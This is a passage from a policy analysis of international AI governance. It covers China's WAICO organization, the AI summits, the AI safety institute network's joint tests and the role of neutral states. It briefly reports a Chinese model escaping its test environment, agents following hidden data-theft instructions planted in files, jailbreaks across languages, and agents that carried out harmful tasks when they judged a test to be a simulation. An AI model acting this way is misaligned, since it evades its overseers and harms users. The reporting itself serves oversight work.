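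The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras fears that WAICO could start with so few members that it would hardly be multilateral. With three members, two could hold a valid meeting and make every decision. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua also reported that three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China was the first country to ratify. At least two more countries still had to do so.

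### Who joined and who stayed out

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
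|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North and East Africa | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya | Sudan, Tanzania |
| West, Central and southern Africa | Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
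| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Most of these countries have little AI industry of their own. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all 29 original signatories as part of the Global South, though the term does not usually include Russia or Serbia. The membership extends beyond China's closest partners. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have substantial ties with the West, and Vietnam has a long-running maritime dispute with China.

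Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the conference after the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, so many governments came to Shanghai without signing. Thailand's prime minister attended, but neither Thailand nor Singapore is on SESEC's list. Seven of the other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are on it.

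The United States, Japan, India, Britain and every EU member also stayed out. They have said little in public about why, so their reasons partly have to be inferred. The United States rejects global governance of AI in general, and *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) notes that the US national AI plan aims to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". Magliveras thinks the EU has no need for WAICO because it has its own binding law. India competes with China for leadership of the developing world, which probably explains its absence better than anything in the agreement. India's World, a foreign policy magazine, expects no Western or strongly Western-aligned country to join.

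Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, thinks WAICO appeals to its members because it may give them access to AI. She adds that China can look like the steadier partner, since Washington briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. Her comments appear in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

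### How much of it is about safety?

Article 2 of the agreement lists four purposes. One is to deal with AI risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. The other three are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, and bridge the AI divide.

The functions in Article 3 say more about what the staff would do all day, and they lean further towards development:

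- matching members that need AI products and services with members that supply them
- cooperating on capacity-building
- coordinating national strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice
- promoting joint research and open-source AI
- promoting global governance in step with the UN
- working with other international organizations.

None of these specifically covers testing models, reporting incidents or keeping autonomous systems under control, so WAICO could take up safety work only as a technical standard or a shared practice. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, as the General Assembly limited the UN's Scientific Panel.

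The open-source function could add to the risks. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models alone have had nearly a billion downloads, according to Chatham House. An organization that helps dozens of governments adopt such models will spread their flaws along with their benefits, unless someone tests the models first.

Xi Jinping announced WAICO's creation on 17 July, in his first in-person appearance at the Shanghai conference. He presented it as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi said no single country should dominate AI and warned against "new historical injustice" in the field.

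Xi also said that AI must stay under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. Chatham House says that human control in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). That is partly right, but the CAC has also warned Chinese developers about systems that copy themselves and escape their operators. Foreign governments could usefully discuss an emergency response system with China, but as reported, Xi did not ask WAICO to build one.

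His firmest promises were about development. Over the next five years, China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and open AI cooperation centers with groups such as ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League. It will also promote its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

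The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 signatories if no one else gets any. This could make a difference to a small ministry, but it will do little to narrow the overall AI divide. China made all the promises itself and could keep them without WAICO. Blablová calls the organization an "institutionalized container" for projects that China already runs with individual countries.

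Little has happened since to suggest a larger role for safety. In August WAICO was still settling its leadership, according to SESEC. In November Guo said that China would work to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. In Xinhua's account, he did not mention AI risks.

### A voice for poorer countries

Supporters see WAICO as a way to include countries left out of AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("In global AI governance, action is what counts"), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026), argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. The argument is self-serving, but the UN Panel's count of 118 countries outside the main discussions supports it. An independent source, Nature's editorial *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025), also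 urged governments to back China's plan, arguing that a body to coordinate AI regulation was in every country's interest.

A seat in WAICO could matter for safety because its members use Chinese models. Chinese officials can dismiss an American complaint about a model's safeguards as an attempt to hold China back, but they would find it harder to dismiss the same complaint from Kenya and Malaysia inside an organization that China founded. Blablová also thinks that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese and other models.

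But members will have a say over safety only if they use the Council to address it. Governments ranked capacity-building highly at the UN, so WAICO's members may be content to take the training places and leave the difficult questions to Beijing.

### A bloc outside the UN

Critics think China wants WAICO mainly to win support for its own positions. Basu, writing two months before the signing, expected Beijing to build agreement on AI governance inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Thirty-eight states are a fifth of the General Assembly, which is far from a majority but a large group to start from when most governments have no settled view.

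Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 worries more about WAICO's routine work. In his comments for CEIAS, he argues that training officials, setting technical standards and building networks gradually shape what governments accept as good practice, even if WAICO never replaces another organization. In his view, China's version of good practice leaves states free to control information without regard for human rights. Basu adds that Chinese models may censor text on subjects such as the right to protest in any country where people use them.

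The danger for AI safety is that the two camps will test for different things. If WAICO turned China's content-security checks into a common standard, a ministry in Zambia could certify a model as safe even though nobody had tested it for biological risks. Western governments would then distrust the certificate and learn little from an incident report based on it.

Some Chinese analysts also describe a world of two camps. According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute contrasts an open, development-minded approach built around WAICO with an American one built on export controls and exclusive groups. One such group is the US-led Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and AI. Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is formally open to every state, but that matters less if one side's allies never apply.

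The evidence so far is inconclusive. Basu found in May that developing countries had not endorsed China's new institution. Signatures since then have made that finding out of date, but they are weak evidence of loyalty, because signing requires little of a state and even China took almost four months to ratify. WAICO also doesn't require exclusivity. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is based on human rights, in 2024. It signed the WAICO agreement two years later. For now WAICO looks more like a club that states join for its benefits than a disciplined bloc, though that could change once it starts adopting standards.

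### What Guterres said in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and both sides can quote his remarks at the conference the next day. He gave China a clear endorsement, calling WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which he praised as a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and WAICO offers one to countries such as Lesotho and Laos.

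But Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He was probably thinking of American companies, among others, but his words also apply to an organization that one country designed and hosts. In the UN's text of the speech (Guterres, 2026), he turned directly from WAICO to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the UN's own AI bodies. Xinhua's report quoted his praise and the line about the table but left out the Compact.

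His visit probably made it easier for hesitant governments to sign, but it did not make WAICO answerable to the UN. Under the agreement, WAICO should promote "convergence" with the UN process, and Magliveras thinks its rules could eventually contribute to the Global Dialogue. A simple test of convergence would be whether WAICO adopts the UN's terminology and incident forms or writes its own.

### Should a European or neutral state join?

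A European or neutral member could help write the rules of procedure, propose working groups and vote. The first sessions matter most, because the agreement leaves many details open. A member would also get regular contact with Chinese officials and with the governments that are adopting Chinese models. It could leave after a year if membership proved disappointing.

Joining would still have major disadvantages. Caster calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe, because a European state has lent early legitimacy to an organization that he expects to normalize China's approach. Switzerland or Norway would lend it far more legitimacy by joining. Any Western member would sit on a Council with Russia, Belarus and Iran, and sharing technical knowledge there could conflict with sanctions. It could also lose votes on standards and still seem to have helped write them. The AI Act would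 still bind an EU member state whatever the Council decided. Washington would probably regard any Western member as less neutral, which would be a serious loss for a state that hopes to host talks or carry messages between the United States and China.

A state would commit to much less as an observer than as a member. The Council can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization, according to SESEC. An observer could follow the discussion of standards and warn early if WAICO's safety tests were diverging from everyone else's. It would have no vote and would not have to pay a member's contribution. China would still advertise the observer's presence, as it has done with UN officials, so the observer should ask for something in return, such as a place in any working group on testing. If there is no such group, a European state can learn most of what it needs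 from the embassies of friendly members.

### Could a founder bring safety in?

Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan could propose safety work without appearing to act for the United States. Brazil and Indonesia also share one of China's grievances, because November's US chip rule requires licences for exports to both countries.

Brazil, Kazakhstan and Indonesia each have a particular strength. Brazil chaired BRICS when the group issued its 2025 statement on AI governance, so Brazilian diplomats have recent experience of drafting such texts with China. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister, who is also its minister for AI, to sign the agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, so he has reason to want it to do more than offer training places. Indonesia has the largest population of any member after China and many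 languages in which nobody has tested AI models thoroughly. But its minister's slogan in Geneva was "capacity before compliance", so it is the least likely of the three to begin with safety.

A proposal would do best as capacity-building, like the training in model testing that the UN could offer. Indonesia could ask that some of the 5,000 places go to such training, and ask for a working group to test widely used open-weight models. Members would report dangerous answers, and agents that broke into computer systems, to each other on the same short form that some governments want to introduce through the UN. This proposal fits three of WAICO's functions.

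Members also have some leverage because Chinese companies want their business. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. Governments that have built public services on these models will want a guarantee that new versions remain available, and they could ask for test results at the same time. Few could credibly threaten to leave, though, because American models cost more and come with political conditions of their own.

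The larger problem is that most members have no laboratory that could examine a frontier model, and if Chinese institutes did all the testing, outsiders would doubt the results. The agreement lets the Council accept money from governments, and Magliveras presumes that these need not be members. If so, Switzerland or the Netherlands could pay for test teams in Jakarta or Astana without joining WAICO, on condition that the teams publish their findings. If the Council turned the money down, the same governments could fund the teams directly.

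## Have the AI summits and safety institutes kept China involved?

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and China has sent a delegation to each. Safety takes up less of the summits' agenda than it used to. Some of the same governments also set up a network of AI safety institutes, which tests models jointly. China has never belonged to the network, so it has no part in this technical work.

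| Summit | Host | China's delegation | What China signed | United States | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Vice minister, at the ministerial meeting only | The Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Almost the whole agenda |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | At the ministerial meeting only | No government text | Signed both main texts | Large, alongside innovation and inclusion |
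| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Vice premier | The summit statement | Refused to sign | One theme among several |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Below leader level | The summit declaration | Signed | Small, behind development and adoption |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Switzerland | Not yet announced | – | Not yet announced | Part of one of two priorities |

### Britain's invitation to China

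Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the Bletchley Park summit over objections from his own party. The timing was awkward because newspapers had reported in September 2023 that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for China, in a case that prosecutors later dropped. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak defended the invitation, saying there could be no serious AI strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

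He also limited what China could attend. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the first two summits invited China only to the ministerial meeting. This limit largely addressed the worry about secrets, since ministers at Bletchley discussed risks in general terms and did not compare test methods. It did less to ease the worry that Beijing would gain prestige. In return, China joined the United States, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

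A signature of that kind commits a country to little. In May 2024 The Diplomat still called China's position on AI risk the least clear of any major player's, partly because outsiders knew so little about its military uses of AI. It also noted that Washington had publicly pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and Beijing had not. Xi gave that assurance later that year, but directly to Biden rather than at an AI summit.

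Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Britain was right to invite China and should go further. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) argues that London could serve as a bridge between Washington and Beijing because it can bring people together. Britain had founded the first AI safety institute, held the first summit and paid for the first international scientific report on AI safety, and Chinese leaders regularly praised the Bletchley summit. Singer also thinks British and Chinese interests overlap on a few specific dangers. Neither country wants AI to help a terrorist with a bioweapon, or a model in its power grid to deceive the people who run it.

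Singer proposed three kinds of joint work from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists. Governments would agree on how their AI safety authorities contact each other in an emergency, set out what a developer must show before it continues with a risky model, and pay for independent research on verification. He would leave out issues of free expression, because Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". He accepted that some technical exchanges could make Chinese models more capable, but thought Britain had enough expertise to tell which ones.

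His article appeared on 18 October 2024, the day Britain's foreign secretary, David Lammy, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing. Political contact has grown since. In January 2026 Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit Beijing since 2018, but the results the two governments advertised were mainly commercial, such as lower Chinese tariffs on whisky. The best-documented British work on Chinese AI is the AI Security Institute's testing of Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that got out of its test environment. That work was technical and did not need the involvement of any Chinese official.

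The case for London as a bridge is weaker now than when Singer made it. The United States and China have their own dialogue, and in Paris Britain sided with the United States against a text that China had signed. But Britain now has first-hand evidence of how a leading Chinese model behaves, which it lacked in 2023. British officials would have more to offer than a venue if they could show the Cyberspace Administration of China how Kimi K3 got out.

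### From Seoul to Geneva

The Seoul summit produced the most specific safety text of the series. According to the law firm Freshfields, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose "severe risks". Their examples were helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later.

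Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists China among the governments at the session, but the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not list it among the signatories. An account by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada implies that Chinese representatives signed the statement, which seems to be a mistake. Neither government has explained whether China refused to sign or the hosts never expected it to.

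One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 others, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in pledging to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). The pledge was voluntary, but it committed Zhipu to more than China's government had accepted.

France shifted the focus away from safety, calling its meeting the AI Action Summit and giving much of the agenda to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who was much more senior than the vice minister it sent to Bletchley, and joined about 60 governments in a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement mentioned safety but contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global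 governance and did too little on national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China signed the same declaration, along with more than 80 other countries. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so the United States evidently did not think the declaration committed it to any. Neither Xi nor Premier Li Qiang attended, and the meeting fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, when much of China is on holiday.

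The more detailed safety discussion in New Delhi took place at events nonprofits organized around the summit. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes one such event, a session held by AI Safety Connect. The panel included two Asian ministers and a World Bank vice president but no speaker from China. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, called coordinated incident reporting the most critical piece of safety infrastructure to build now and said it could grow into an international response center. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who now campaigns for a slowdown, said the greatest danger was the race among leading laboratories.

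Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN Dialogue meets in New York. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "use" matters because most of the dangers ministers listed in Seoul arise from what a model can do, even when most people use it carefully. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, also wants to stress the participation of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

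The Swiss agenda can still change. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is shaping it as the government's delegate, and preparatory events will be open to governments, companies and researchers. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda. A government that wants to revive the Seoul thresholds could propose a preparatory event on them and ask Gianotti to invite Chinese laboratories. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026), so a government that waits until then will have to persuade a different host.

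### Did wider participation cost the summits their safety content?

The number of countries signing the main text roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the safety commitments got vaguer. This was partly because France and India, as hosts, wanted many signatures, and a statement that 60 or 80 governments can accept will rarely contain a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Governments without frontier laboratories also have good reasons to care more about access to AI, as the UN's consultations showed.

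But China's presence was probably not why the texts became weaker. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit that focused most narrowly on catastrophic risk, when fewer than 30 countries took part. The largest change came with a new American administration that disliked the word "safety", and with hosts who wanted to attract investment. Vance would presumably have given much the same speech in Paris if China had stayed away.

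The best counterevidence is the Seoul statement, the only text with a specific task and a deadline, which China did not sign. Beijing may be willing to sign general warnings but not to accept thresholds that others have drafted. One case is not enough to be sure, especially as China took no part in the leaders' session the day before. A better test would be to involve Chinese experts in drafting a threshold from the start and see whether their government accepted it.

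The summits have therefore been useful mainly for keeping China in a forum that the United States also attends. They have not produced a safety commitment shared by the two governments that is more precise than the one both signed in 2023.

### The network of institutes

The technical work moved to a smaller group. At the leaders' session in Seoul, ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In an annex, they said they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya,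 Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to share research, develop good testing practices and find common ways to interpret the results.

In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States, its first chair, had renamed its own institute six months earlier. The network's new name probably helped keep the United States in the group. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to describe joint work to American officials as addressing catastrophic risk or cybersecurity, not "AI safety".

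UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members at their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, where they presented their first guide to good practice. The guide explains how outside evaluators can choose tests, bring out a model's full capabilities and make results comparable.

### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, whether it made up answers, and performance in several languages. NIST reports that small differences in method could affect the scores. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and disagree about it in good faith, which is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on test results.

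The second test examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", or attempts to persuade a model to break its rules. Another model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades.

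No Chinese institute took part in the exercise, although it tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 percent, and worked worst against jailbreaks. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as did languages with less training data. In Mandarin, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Australia's institute repeated the Mandarin tests independently.

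The third test, published in July 2025, dealt with agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part. One fraud task told the agent to create a false identity and apply for a US social security number. In other tasks the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained hidden instructions to steal data.

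The agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots had. One passed about 46 percent on average across languages, and the other about 23 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. Some agents identified the test as a simulation and carried out the harmful task, while warning against doing so in real life.

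The models that graded the agents were unreliable too. Depending on the model and the language, they disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both models were stricter than the humans. The cybersecurity team found that changing the setting that controls how random a model's answers are made one model clearly worse at hacking tasks and left the other unaffected. As in the pilot, the institutes learned more about how to test models than about which models were safe, and that was their stated aim.

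*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., November 2026), a study of the network, found no published joint test after the third. It also found that the institutes leading each test ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the tests. There is no record that Canada did either, and Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the division of labor.

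### Why China is not a member

The members have not published a reason for China's absence, but the history suggests several. The network grew out of the Seoul leaders' session, to which the hosts had not invited China. In November 2024 China also had no obvious institute to send. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared three months later, and it cannot act for the state. The American institute, the network's first chair, was then setting up a task force with the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, and was unlikely to want China as a member.

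Beijing may not have wanted to join, either. It prefers the UN, and if it joined the network late, the methods would already be settled. In Kenya's role, China would translate prompts and write tasks for an evaluation that Singapore and Britain designed and ran. China has its own frontier laboratories and would probably find that role insulting.

China's absence still deprives the network of expertise. Chinese open-weight models are used in every member country, and the people who know most about their safeguards work in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai. The network already depends on Chinese research to some extent. Of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaks in the third test, 31 came from Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection that researchers at Tsinghua University developed.

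### Three forms of partial inclusion

Full Chinese membership is unrealistic while Washington treats Chinese AI as a security threat. The members could instead admit Chinese observers, invite a Chinese laboratory to a single test, or deal with a separate Chinese network.

Observer status would be the easiest option to arrange. Scientists from governments outside the network attended the San Francisco meeting, so there is a precedent. The security objection is that an observer learns what the institutes cannot yet detect, and a state that knows the gaps can train models to evade the institutes' tests. Members would also speak less frankly. The answer is to divide the meeting, as Britain divided the Bletchley summit, with an open day on published methods and a closed day for members. China would learn little on the open day that it could not read in the guide, so it might send someone junior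 or nobody.

A joint test would achieve more. Western officials object to technical talks in general because testing skills can also help make models more capable, and the same objection applies to a joint test. American companies might also stop sharing unreleased models with an institute that worked with Chinese colleagues. The US institute has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026, and older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tanner and colleagues.

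Both risks are small if the test resembles the network's second one, which used downloadable models and mostly public prompts. The members would leave out the cybersecurity tasks. They could follow a rule that Canada's institute has already proposed, publishing their aims and methods but withholding data on weapons and hacking and any working jailbreaks. Washington would find it awkward to object, since Bessent himself expects to exchange testing methods with Beijing. If the United States stayed out, the others could go ahead without it, as they did in the third test.

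A separate Chinese network may be forming anyway. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, used a UN-backed summit in Geneva to launch an initiative on evaluating AI models. It called on organizations worldwide to pool their tests and expertise, according to Tanner and colleagues. Such a body couldn't leak the existing network's secrets because it wouldn't have them. But like WAICO, it could spread weaker or political tests, and Western institutes would seem to endorse those tests by cooperating. They can reduce that risk by exchanging results only on named tests that both sides have published in full.

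Even then, two sets of scores would be hard to compare, given the pilot's findings on small differences in method. The institutes would need to run at least one identical test. Singapore's institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each give the same prompts on fraud and violent crime to Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, in English and Mandarin. Each would run the models on its own computers, so that neither side only supplied translations, and native speakers from both would grade the answers. If the scores differed, the teams would have to determine whether the cause was a software setting, a translation or a disagreement about what counts as a safe answer.

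## What can neutral states such as Switzerland and Singapore offer?

Singapore could credibly run a joint test with a Shanghai laboratory because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Other states are acceptable to both governments for different reasons. Switzerland is legally neutral, so it belongs to no military alliance and stays out of wars between other states. The Gulf monarchies deal with both American and Chinese technology companies. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, has moral standing and no AI industry to protect.

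Neutral states can all offer a venue for talks, but the United States and China hardly need one at present. Singapore can also offer test results that neither power produced, which are scarcer than venues. However, it depends on American chips and models for this testing, which makes it least neutral in the work where its neutrality would be most useful.

### Switzerland

Geneva hosted the US-China talks on AI in 2024 and the UN's first Global Dialogue, and the next AI summit will take place there in June 2027. American and Chinese negotiators also agreed there in May 2025 to cut tariffs that had risen above 100 percent.

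The 2024 talks show that a good venue can do little by itself. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who worked on China, calls them "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blames poor preparation, because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. The Swiss could not fix that on the day. If both governments had let a Swiss diplomat carry draft agendas between them, someone might have noticed the mismatch weeks earlier. Switzerland has done similar work since 1980, passing messages between Washington and Tehran.

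Geneva also has specialists, since the UN's telecommunications agency and its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, are both based there. At a UNIDIR conference in the summer of 2026, R. David Edelman of the Brookings Institution and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University jointly described the unofficial dialogue that their institutions have run for seven years. In the Brookings recording, Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" UN processes usually don't invite companies or civil society, even though AI is mostly a private-sector invention. If governments negotiated incident warnings this way, the engineers who are likely to notice an incident first would be absent.

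Geneva's private mediators can invite anyone they like. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which brought Indonesia's government and Acehnese rebels to talks in 2000, has convened Chinese and American experts on military AI. In 2023 another private mediator, the Shaikh Group, held two meetings in Geneva between Chinese experts and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. Governments can disown such meetings, which lets participants try out ideas but also means nobody has to act on the results.

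Some people in Geneva also want to draft agreements. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) backs a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk". Governments would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The lack of agreed definitions is the most obvious gap in the US-China incident channel. But the Trump administration would probably reject anything called a global compact, so a Geneva drafter would do better to offer the two governments only the definitions.

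The Swiss government has some experience drafting AI treaties, because one of its officials, Thomas Schneider, chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention. China did not take part, so those negotiations are a poor guide to what Beijing would sign.

Legal neutrality also protects a host only while both sides believe the host is neutral. In 2022 Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia. The law of neutrality permitted this, since it deals with military support, but Moscow declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. If China attacked Taiwan, Switzerland would again have to decide whether to adopt sanctions, at a time when the United States and China might badly need a go-between.

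Neutrality also does not guarantee access to technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration drew up a rule that gave 18 allies and partners, but not Switzerland, nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it.

### The Holy See

On 16 July 2026, the day of the WAICO signing, a group of Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war issued the Rome Declaration on disarming AI. Greminger cites the declaration, along with a call by Xi for measures against AI risks, as a hint that a "quiet convergence" on extreme risks may be possible. This reads a lot into the declaration, since laureates do not act for governments. Such a declaration can make a danger harder for politicians to ignore, but others must still set thresholds and staff a hotline.

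The Vatican has mediated between states before. Argentina and Chile came close to war in 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel, and papal mediation led to a treaty in 1984. But both were Catholic countries where the pope had unusual authority, which he does not have in China. The Holy See also still has diplomatic relations with Taipei instead of Beijing, and Chinese officials could hardly attend formal talks in the Vatican without seeming to overlook this.

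The Holy See also has interests in China. Since 2018 it has had an agreement with Beijing on appointing Catholic bishops there, which gives Beijing leverage. The Vatican could more realistically host meetings of experts. In 2017 Huang Jiefu, a former Chinese deputy health minister, attended a Vatican conference on organ trafficking, and critics complained that the invitation made China's transplant system look respectable. The Vatican would face similar complaints if it invited Chinese AI officials, but it could expect some of the officials to attend.

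### Singapore

Singapore's defense minister, Chan Chun Sing, says that the country "always chooses Singapore's side" and that staying relevant to both the United States and China takes trust and credibility (Yeo, 2026, *Singapore 'always chooses Singapore's side' amid US-China rivalry*). This does not require treating the two powers the same. In *What the great powers demand of Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026), Ng Chee Khern argues that only the United States can realistically balance China in the region, so a continued American presence matters to Singapore. While both powers are there, each has a reason to court small states, which a single dominant power could take for granted.

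Beijing knows of this preference and deals with Singapore anyway, which fits Zartman and Touval's finding that a mediator does not have to be impartial. Singapore has also hosted more difficult meetings than AI talks, including Xi's with Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, in 2015 and Trump's with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018.

Singapore's reasons for bringing people together on AI are practical. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, told a panel in New Delhi in February that small states can't dictate the rules for AI systems built elsewhere, but they can turn scientific knowledge into policy and check whether it works. She compared this to aviation, where authorities set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after a lot of research and simulation, according to Digital Watch. She also wants countries' standards to be compatible, so that companies don't have to pay for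 separate tests in each market.

This approach has given Singapore testing experience that Switzerland lacks. Its AI safety institute led the joint tests on languages and on fraud, so its officials have seen how two competent teams can get different scores from the same model. Singapore also brought together researchers to agree on priorities for safety work, in the Singapore Consensus.

Singapore also has working-level contact with both governments. Its digital ministry told parliament in September that Singapore has a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China (MDDI, 2026). Teo sits on a new UN-backed commission on AI that has members from both countries. Singapore has also added digital policy to the work of the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members. If the forum's members adopted a common form for reporting AI incidents, more than half of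 UN members would be using it.

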